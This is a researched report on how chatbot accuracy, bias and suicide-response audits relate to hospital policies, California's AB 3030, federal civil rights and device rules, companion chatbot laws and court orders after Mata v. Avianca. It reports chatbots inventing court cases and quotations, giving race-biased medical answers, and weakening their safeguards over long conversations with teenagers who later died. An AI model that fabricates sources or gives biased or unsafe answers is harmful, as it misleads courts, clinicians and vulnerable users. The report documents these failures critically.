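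Hospital rules on chatbots mostly take four forms: bans, lists of approved tools, human review, and notice to patients. Concerns about privacy explain the bans and lists of approved tools better than concerns about accuracy do.

In May 2023, the South Metropolitan Health Service in Perth, Western Australia, which runs several public hospitals, issued the best-known early ban. It told staff to stop using ChatGPT for work after learning of its use in medical notes. The chief executive stressed that there was no assurance of patient confidentiality. An audit of wrong answers would not have addressed this concern, because a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a public website has disclosed it even if the reply is accurate.

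US hospitals faced the same difficulty under HIPAA, which limits how they may share identifiable patient information with outside companies. The law kept Ayers and colleagues from using real patient messages, and it is why Stanford piloted a HIPAA-compliant version of GPT-4 inside Epic's software while the public website remained unsuitable. A list of approved tools largely reflects the contracts and security checks behind each product, so a chatbot without them would be left off even if it had better audit results.

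Human review has a stronger connection to accuracy. Ayers and colleagues had recommended that clinicians check drafts for false information, and Epic's feature left the decision to send with the clinician. Still, hospitals had reason to require review without an audit. OpenAI had warned of wrong answers from the start. Microsoft stated in a footnote to the April 2023 announcement that its OpenAI service was not intended to replace a clinician's judgement and that users were responsible for complying with regulations. Any hospital lawyer who read that footnote would have asked for a clinician to approve each message. The review requirement is best graded as "matched without citation".

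By default, San Diego also ended each reply that began as an AI draft with a statement that part of it had been generated automatically and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. Tai-Seale and colleagues gave transparency as the reason and cited no accuracy finding. The wording implied that the physician had changed the draft, so a physician who sent one unchanged would presumably have had to correct the statement.

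In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary national guidance on the responsible use of AI that covers all of these subjects. They recommended that hospitals set up a governance structure, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, monitor tools after introducing them, check for bias, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance covers AI in general, so most of it would apply equally to software that reads X-rays. The advice to monitor tools locally is the closest to what the auditors wanted, because a hospital that follows it will test the version it uses.

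Many hospitals were not yet checking older kinds of AI for local accuracy or bias. In a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's chance of deteriorating, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. The survey covered what hospitals did, and some may well have written policies that they do not follow.

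Hospitals' own tests have probably shaped AI-drafted replies more than published audits have. The New York hospital changed its prompts, and more clinicians then used the drafts. Such tests cover a hospital's own software, staff and patients, and the results are available while the product is still in use.

### California's AB 3030

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. It doesn't cover messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters. Each communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat or video. In an audio message, it must be spoken at the start and the end.

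The law took effect on 1 January 2025. It lists no specific penalties, according to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024). Violations by facilities and clinics fall under existing enforcement powers, and the state's medical boards handle violations by individual physicians.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the communication. Legislators added that exemption late, and it reversed their earlier approach.

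| Version of the bill | Messages a clinician has reviewed |
|---|---|
| Before the privacy committee's hearing, April 2024 | Notice required, and it may mention the review |
| Committee's amendments, 23 April 2024 | Notice required, and it must mention both the AI and the review |
| Amended version, 27 June 2024 | Written messages exempt |
| Final law, 28 September 2024 | All communications exempt |

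The April wording would have required roughly what San Diego was already telling patients. In May, when the bill still required a notice on reviewed messages, staff of the Medical Board of California (2024) described it as consistent with guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards. By August the board was telling its members about the new exemption for reviewed messages. That month the California Hospital Association (2024), in a joint letter with the state's medical association, took a neutral position and thanked the bill's author for productive discussions and the latest amendment. The letter suggests that negotiation with hospitals and doctors shaped the final text, but it does not show who asked for the exemption.

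The audits had little visible influence on the bill's early drafting record. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the April hearing, *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), lists bias, memory and hallucination as the three main risks. To explain hallucination, the committee's analyst quoted a computer scientist from a *New York Times* article and gave the example of a chatbot telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets, which he noted had not happened. He cited research only for bias, including a study of a tool that estimated the risks of vaginal birth after a caesarean, and an outside test of five companies' speech recognition systems on Black and white speakers, which was similar to the chatbot audits but examined a different technology.

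The analyst could have used better evidence on patient messages. Garcia's and Tai-Seale's papers, both from California hospitals, had appeared in the five weeks before the hearing. Chen, Guevara and colleagues published their findings on harmful drafts the day after the hearing. The analysis agrees with the audits on false answers without citing them, and its discussion of drafted messages shows no trace of them. Assemblymember Calderon, who wrote the bill, gave a more practical reason for it, that pilot programmes across the state were already testing AI in patient communications. The law was a response to these products, which the audits had not prompted.

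### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The exemption makes sense if a clinician who reviews a draft will correct any errors in it. The law does not define "read and reviewed", so a glance might qualify. In San Diego, physicians with access to drafts typically spent about half a minute reading both the patient's message and the draft before they began a reply.

The oncologists in the Brigham study edited with some care because they knew they were being studied, but GPT-4's drafts still influenced them. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, but less often included advice to come in for an evaluation or information about what the doctor would do next.

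The oncologists also agreed with one another more after editing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues welcomed the consistency but suspected that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient, when they were supposed to be using it to express their own. The increase suggests that a reviewed message differs from the one the doctor would have written, though it doesn't prove that doctors let errors through, because a doctor may keep a draft because it is good.

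Some evidence indicates that clinicians do check the drafts. When one San Diego draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for a sore elbow, the physician kept only the opening sentence and told the patient that an examination should come first. Clinicians also reject four drafts in five, which is reassuring up to a point because it shows they are not approving everything. But this checking could weaken as drafts improve, because people are less careful when a tool is usually right. One San Diego physician who was enthusiastic about the drafts still worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

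None of these studies measured how many known errors reviewers let through. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, had suggested a way to measure this in comments to the Science Media Centre in April 2023. A hospital could occasionally insert a deliberately wrong draft and see whether the clinician noticed. The hospital would have to stop the draft from reaching the patient, but the results would be far more useful to a legislator than another preference rating.

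The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to rely on review when they might otherwise have told patients about the AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, the study with members of the public, found that people rated replies as more empathic if they believed a physician had written them, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies with a physician's name on them. A clinic that cares about patient satisfaction therefore gains from leaving the notice off, which AB 3030 allows once a clinician has reviewed the message.

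A 2026 California bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), would require health facilities to tell staff that they may override an AI tool's output when their professional judgement calls for it. This would help a nurse who notices an error in an AI draft but hesitates to contradict the software, though not one who misses the error.

Some systems now send patients answers that no one has reviewed. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, June 2026) describes a chatbot that UC San Diego Health's patients use directly. If no clinician reads its answers first, the exemption cannot apply, and the hospital must display the notice whenever the conversation concerns the patient's health.

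## Health regulators, civil rights rules and state chatbot laws

AB 3030 deals with messages from hospitals and clinics. US officials have also addressed medical chatbots through civil rights law, medical device regulation and, since 2025, state laws on therapy and companion chatbots. Auditors tested chatbots for racial bias and for how they handled suicide risk in 2023, early enough that most of these officials could have used the results.

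### Two audits of racial bias

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from a blood test, using an equation called eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate). Older versions adjusted the result for Black patients in a way that made their kidneys look healthier, so these patients had to be sicker than others to qualify for the same care. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation that leaves race out.

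In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested whether chatbots still repeated this and other discredited ideas. Four physicians wrote nine questions, some based on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. Between May and August 2023, the team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, for 45 replies per model. Two physicians checked every reply for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

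All four models made race-based claims in some replies. When the team asked how to calculate eGFR, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, whether or not the question mentioned a Black patient. Race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question mentioned race. All the models wrongly said that skin thickness differs between Black and white people, but all rejected the idea that white people have larger brains.

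The bad replies often appeared in only some of the five runs. Omiye and colleagues chose their questions to expose known faults, so the results don't show how often the models err in ordinary use. But companies were already starting to connect such models to patients' records, and the team urged medical centres to use "extreme caution".

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tested for subtler bias. They varied only the patient's gender and race or ethnicity in 19 teaching cases and ran each version 25 times. In seven cases, the change significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. For a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis, infectious mononucleosis, first for every white patient, but in only 32 of 50 replies each for Hispanic men and Asian men. In the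 remaining replies for these two groups, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

In a separate heart case, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of replies about a man and 58% of replies about a woman with the same symptoms. In an earlier study, cardiologists showed no such gap for stress tests, but they favoured men for another test, angiography. GPT-4 was also more likely to rate pain as possibly exaggerated in white men than in Black, Hispanic or Asian patients. Because the bias did not always run against the same groups, an average score would have hidden much of it.

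Zack and colleagues also doubted that a clinician seeing one patient at a time would notice these differences, which is a problem for any rule that relies on human review, as AB 3030 does.

Later studies disagree about how widespread the bias is. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. Some of them found little or none, including one on GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. *Same child, different risk* (2026) describes the evidence of bias in commercial models as growing and still cites Omiye's audit.

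### The evidence behind the civil rights rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US health department's civil rights office, the HHS Office for Civil Rights, applied this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers everything from paper flowcharts to AI, as long as the tool supports clinical decisions. Section 92.210 of the rule has three parts:

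- Hospitals, insurers and other covered bodies must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

In its long explanation of this provision, the office cited sources including a 2020 article on race adjustments in clinical algorithms, the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues that the AMA also cited, and investigations of insurers' algorithms by the news organisations STAT and ProPublica. It also cited three studies of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen and can read too high in patients with darker skin. The office named no chatbot audit in its account of how tools discriminate and how hospitals can detect it.

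Timing doesn't explain the omission. The office cited a July 2023 preprint about a database of clinical algorithms that use race. *Coding Inequity* (2023), a preprint from Zack's team, appeared on the same server that month. The office also acknowledged a "recent surge in academic research" on harmful tools, but referred readers to its August 2022 proposal for details, which predates ChatGPT.

The office's main example of a biased tool was the kidney equation, which Omiye's team had also tested. Both took the example from the same earlier medical debate and cite the same task force, so the overlap is not a sign of influence. The idea of extending the rule to AI also came earlier, since the office had asked for comments on it in its 2022 proposal. Both audits get the grade "no trace" here.

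Peer-reviewed audits may matter more in enforcement than they did in drafting. The office called peer-reviewed studies "a reliable source of information" about tools that may discriminate. When it judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, which could include reading medical journals. A hospital that used GPT-4 for diagnosis might therefore find it hard to claim it didn't know about Zack's results.

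It is less clear whether the duty to identify tools covers a chatbot. The rule describes tools that use race as an input, as the old kidney equation did. A chatbot has no fixed list of inputs, and in Omiye's audit it could bring up race when nobody had mentioned it. The general ban on discrimination would probably still apply to a hospital that acted on such an answer.

In January 2025 the office explained the rule to hospitals and insurers in an open letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Its four examples were a flowchart for rationing emergency care, a policy for checking and buying tools, the kidney equation and the pulse oximeter. The letter cited a *JAMA* article on the kidney equation, a government web page on AI and patient safety, and two general frameworks for managing AI risks, one for generative AI.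 None of these is a chatbot audit. By contrast, the education department's civil rights office had used an AI-text detector as an example in its guidance two months earlier.

One suggestion in the letter resembles Zack's method. The office wrote that staff could check whether a tool's output varies with its measurements of race, sex or another protected characteristic. This counts as "matched without citation", but it is weak evidence of influence, because researchers have run similar tests on employers for decades by sending out identical applications under different names.

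Section 92.210 is still in force. On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS (2026) announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect. The section's general ban has applied since July 2024 and its two further duties since May 2025.

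### Why device law mostly misses general chatbots

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which US law defines largely by what their makers intend them to do. Software that a company sells to diagnose or treat disease is normally a device. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't promote for those purposes usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. OpenAI kept to this distinction when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, describing it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

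Audits therefore have little effect on a chatbot's legal status. Chen's team could show that ChatGPT recommended wrong cancer treatments, but a bad score isn't evidence of what OpenAI intended.

Since 2016, US law has also exempted some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that advises patients does not qualify. The FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption in revised guidance in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

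The conditions come from a statute six years older than ChatGPT, so no chatbot audit can have prompted them. The audits are still relevant to whether independent review works. In Kung's audit, ChatGPT's wrong answers usually came with a coherent explanation, so a doctor who checks only whether the explanation makes sense could easily accept the error.

The FDA consulted outside experts on generative AI at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024. They discussed how to evaluate devices before sale and manage their risks (FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024)) and how to monitor devices after sale (FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024)). Craven reported in *Generative AI* (2024) that participants sometimes disagreed about what the agency should do. The law firm Jones Day concluded in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total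 Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) that generative AI devices might need additional controls.

The consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that the risk of harm would rise substantially without stricter oversight. The two references in its written comments are its own report on AI in health care and the FDA's summary for the meeting. The comments cite no audit directly, though audit findings could have reached the committee through Public Citizen's report.

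The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device, so it asked members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. That question is useful for a company planning a clinical trial, but it does not cover teenagers who confide in general chatbots, a situation that had already reached the courts.

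Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, makes a similar distinction. In March 2023 it said that a general-purpose LLM was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that one adapted for a medical purpose probably would be. Sarraju's and Kung's audits had appeared a few weeks earlier, but the MHRA was applying an existing test of intended purpose, so an error rate would not have changed its answer.

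### Audits of answers about suicide

In *Beyond human expertise*, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2023) tested how the free version of ChatGPT handled two risk factors from a well-known theory of suicide, feeling like a burden and feeling that one doesn't belong. They gave it four versions of a story about Jane, a fictional 37-year-old who is losing her job and whose boyfriend has left her, with each risk factor either low or high. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT three times to rate Jane's condition on scales from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with those of 379 people in Israel trained in mental health professions.

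In the most serious version, the professionals rated the risk of a suicide attempt at 4.08 on average, and ChatGPT rated it at 2.70. ChatGPT rated each of the other three versions at 1.50, so its rating seemed to rise only when both factors were high. Elyoseph and Levkovich advised against using ChatGPT to assess suicide risk and thought it should direct people who ask about suicide to professional help. The study is limited because it used a single fictional patient, Jane, and nobody can check whether the professionals judged her risk correctly.

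The same two researchers repeated the test that summer and published the result seven weeks after the first paper. In *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023), GPT-4 rated the risk of a suicide attempt between 2.0 and 4.0 across the four versions, close to the professionals' ratings each time. An updated GPT-3.5 still rated the most serious version only 2.8. The original warning was therefore out of date for people who paid for GPT-4, but it still applied to those using the free model.

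Someone in crisis is more likely to ask for help than for a risk score. John Ayers, who also led the audit of replies to patients, worked with another team to test how ChatGPT responds to requests for help in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions* (Ayers, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). On 19 December 2022, they gave it 23 requests, such as "I am smoking; can you help me quit?" Two of the researchers judged 21 of the replies to be based on evidence, but only five of the 23 referred the user to a specific service.

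One of those five replies was to a person who wanted to die by suicide. ChatGPT encouraged the person to talk to someone they trusted and gave the contact details of a national lifeline and a crisis text service. Ayers and colleagues proposed that public health agencies give AI companies a list of recommended services, and that new rules might limit the liability of companies that use it. They acknowledged that real people might phrase their requests differently and ask follow-up questions, which the audit did not include.

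### What moved psychologists and legislators

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his long exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

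The 2023 audits tested only short exchanges, so they could not have found that fault. A legislator who had read only Ayers's audit might reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT handled suicidal users well.

The American Psychological Association took up the issue after the first lawsuits. Around the start of 2025 it urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists, citing the cases against Character.AI. It issued health advisories on AI and adolescents in June 2025 and on chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. The advisories draw on a wider body of research, so audits may have informed some of the advice, but they probably did not prompt it, because the association was already campaigning by then.

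The first state laws specifically on therapy and companion chatbots followed in 2025. The grades below refer to the 2023 audits and the text of each law.

| Law | In force since | Main provisions | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data | Matched without citation (comparison with therapists) |
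| Illinois, HB 1806 | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may not make therapeutic decisions | No trace |
| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Companions must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not human | Matched without citation (referral to crisis services) |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors and a right to sue | Matched without citation (referral to crisis services) |

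California's SB 243 is the law with the clearest link to a death. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia filed her lawsuit, and she campaigned for it with him. Its provisions reflect the complaints in such cases. One of them, which nothing in the 2023 audits would have suggested, requires a company to remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

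The duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services resembles what Ayers's team wanted, but this is weak evidence that the audit contributed to it. Crisis lines were standard advice long before chatbots, and ChatGPT had already referred the user to one in the audit.

Deaths explain the two therapy laws less well. Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois bill, said chatbots had pushed people in crisis into dangerous and even fatal situations, but the law mainly reserves therapy for licensed professionals. It bars therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, however accurate the AI is. This would rule out the use of ChatGPT that Elyoseph and Levkovich had tested. The law applies to therapy services, so it may well not cover a general chatbot that its maker does not offer as therapy, and device law does not cover such a chatbot either.

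Utah came closest to adopting an auditor's approach. Under HB 452, a company can gain a legal defence if, among other things, it tests its chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Elyoseph and Levkovich had made a similar comparison on a small scale, but their paper is unlikely to be the source of Utah's requirement. A regulator of therapists would naturally compare a chatbot with a therapist, and the state's AI policy office had studied mental health chatbots before the bill.

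A newer audit had a more visible role in a California bill that failed. In April 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published tests of companion chatbots and concluded that no one under 18 should use them. The group sponsored AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, saying AB 1064 could amount to a ban on minors using such products.

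The timing also points to lawsuits rather than audits as the cause of the companion laws. The 2023 audits had been public for well over a year without leading to such a law, while California's bill appeared within months of Garcia's suit. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws later that year.

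These laws may give auditors more to do. SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals and protocols. The office must publish data from those reports, which outside researchers could compare with their own test results.

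## Invented cases, court orders and lawyers' ethics opinions

Judges, like the state legislators who regulated companion chatbots, acted after an undisputed harm. In late May 2023, national news outlets reported that two New York lawyers had filed a brief citing invented cases, and within days a Texas judge issued the first court order on AI-drafted filings. The first large audits of chatbots' accuracy on case law came out in 2024, too late to prompt the early orders. One of them appeared shortly before the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which cited it in a footnote.

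### The bar exam and its percentile

The best-known legal test of a chatbot in early 2023 had a favourable result. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), first posted on 15 March 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half the marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that AI could now do complex legal tasks as well as humans or better.

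The team worked with Casetext, a company that was building legal software on GPT-4. The testers were therefore outside OpenAI but not disinterested.

Two months later, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, challenged OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2023). The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's figure seemed to come from a chart for a February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

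In the journal version, Martínez (2024) put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates. Using national averages and assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, he then estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile of first-time test-takers and the 48th of those who passed (45th in his table, 48th in his abstract). On the written half, he estimated that it was at the 15th percentile of those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected his conclusion.

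Martínez was probably right about the February chart, but GPT-4 passed even by his lowest estimate. For a practising lawyer, the percentile matters less than the fact that the exam doesn't require candidates to find real precedents and cite them correctly. A model can therefore do well on the exam and still invent its sources.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting court filing and submitted it on 1 March 2023. The bar exam study and GPT-4 itself came out two weeks later, so neither can have misled the lawyers.

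Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together. The two lawyers did not begin to admit what had happened until 25 May.

In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel examined one of the invented opinions in detail. The docket number and page reference for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" belonged to two other cases. The opinion began as a wrongful death claim, turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and cited other cases that did not exist. Schwartz had looked for the full text and failed to find it, but he testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". OpenAI had warned of incorrect answers from the start, but he evidently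 did not infer from this general warning that a whole judgment could be fake.

On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding of bad faith on how the lawyers behaved after others questioned the cases, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April. He needed no new rule, because Rule 11 of the federal civil rules already makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

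### Court orders and the rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

Judge Brantley Starr issued his order in Texas on 30 May 2023, before Castel held his hearing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduced the original text. The order required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing, or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against "print reporters or traditional legal databases". A later version, quoted in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, also covers people who represent themselves.

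Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois soon issued his own order, and JD Supra linked both orders to *Mata* and predicted that more would follow. In September Judge James Soto in Arizona required disclosure, a certificate and a human check. Other judges combined these requirements differently, and some banned the tools. By May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had issued standing orders on AI, so a lawyer with cases before several judges might have to follow several sets of rules.

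In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for all briefs filed with it. Many of the lawyers who commented objected that existing rules already covered false citations. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that using AI would not excuse misconduct.

The large legal audits cannot have prompted the 2023 orders, because the first of them appeared in January 2024. *Mata* is enough to explain the orders. The scandal also influenced the audits, since both research teams used it to explain why their work was needed. A later rule that warns about invented cases is therefore little evidence of the audits' influence, because its drafters and the auditors may both have got the idea from *Mata*.

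Starr's remedy also soon became outdated. In October and November 2023, LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two dominant legal databases in the United States, launched their own AI research tools, so a lawyer who checked ChatGPT's work in a "traditional legal database" could be relying on another AI model to do it.

### How often chatbots got case law wrong

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tried to replace anecdotes like *Mata* with error rates. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on 14 tasks, using more than 800,000 queries. The easy tasks required facts from a case's heading, such as which court decided it. The hardest required the case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for.

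There were too many answers to grade by hand. For nine tasks, the team compared the answers with existing databases of case details and used software to match citations. The other five tasks had no answer key, so the team asked the model each question twice, with its settings adjusted to allow some randomness. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be wrong. The team checked a sample by hand and found GPT-4 about as reliable as people at spotting contradictions.

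The contradiction test misses mistakes that a model repeats consistently, so it gives only a minimum error rate. GPT-4 had its lowest rate on this test, 8%, on questions about what happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision. It tended to answer that the litigation had ended there, which is often untrue but produces no contradiction when repeated.

| Task | GPT-4, Supreme Court cases | GPT-4, trial court cases | GPT-3.5, Supreme Court cases |
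|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Citation | 69% | 27% | 64% |
| Author of the opinion | 80% | 92% | 83% |
| Affirmed or reversed? | 45% | not asked | 50% |
| A quotation from it | 85% | 74% | 100% |
| A case it cites | 83% | 93% | 92% |
| Year it was overruled | 73% | not asked | 98% |
| Does it agree with another case? | 45% | not asked | 46% |
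| Factual background | at least 46% | at least 71% | at least 70% |
| How it reached the court | at least 47% | at least 73% | at least 65% |
| Later history | at least 8% | at least 48% | at least 22% |
| Core legal question | at least 57% | at least 76% | at least 86% |
| Central holding | at least 60% | at least 77% | at least 73% |

The rates for the first nine tasks were measured after the model had seen three sample answers. The last five rows cover only 100 cases at each level. The models did little better than chance on the two yes-or-no questions about the content of a case (whether the court affirmed or reversed, and whether two cases agree). They did well at confirming that a case exists mainly because every case in the test was real and they tended to say yes, so a lawyer learns very little by asking ChatGPT whether its own citation is genuine.

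The sample answers sometimes made a large difference. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly for quotations from trial court opinions, it gave almost no false ones. When they first showed it three examples, every quotation was false. They counted a refusal as "not a hallucination", so GPT-3.5 most likely declined to answer until the examples led it to attempt an answer. They reported no substantial difference between the two ways of asking, which may be true for the other tasks but clearly isn't for this one.

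Writers quote different ranges for the overall result. The first version, in January 2024, covered three models and reported 69% (GPT-3.5) to 88% (Llama 2). The April version added GPT-4 and lowered the bottom of the range to 58%. Some of the same researchers later quoted the range as 58% to 82%, but the April version still has Llama 2 at 88%. All these figures pool the tasks that have an answer key, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a different range.

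The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worse on lower-court cases. They also often accepted false premises. When Dahl and colleagues asked for details of dissents that real Supreme Court justices had never written, GPT-4 accepted the premise 69% of the time. Llama 2 almost never did, but only because it often denied that the case or the judge existed. The researchers concluded that the risks were greatest for people without lawyers, who have the most to gain from free legal help and are the least likely to notice a mistake.

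### Tools built for lawyers

By 2024 legal publishers were selling a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters had bought for $650 million, claimed its product did not make up facts.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly before the test so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones that made the tools fail. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded every answer themselves.

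An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and answers without sources counted as incomplete. A fourth person, who had not seen the first grades, graded 48 answers again and gave the same grade to 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
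| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, working without access to legal documents, hallucinated more often than any of them. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so rarely gave a full answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

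Opposing lawyers caught Schwartz by looking up his cases and finding nothing. That check would have missed most of the errors the team describes, because the research tools usually linked to real cases and misdescribed them. Westlaw's tool produced the false statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. To catch this kind of mistake, a lawyer has to read the case, and that takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

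The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those in Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

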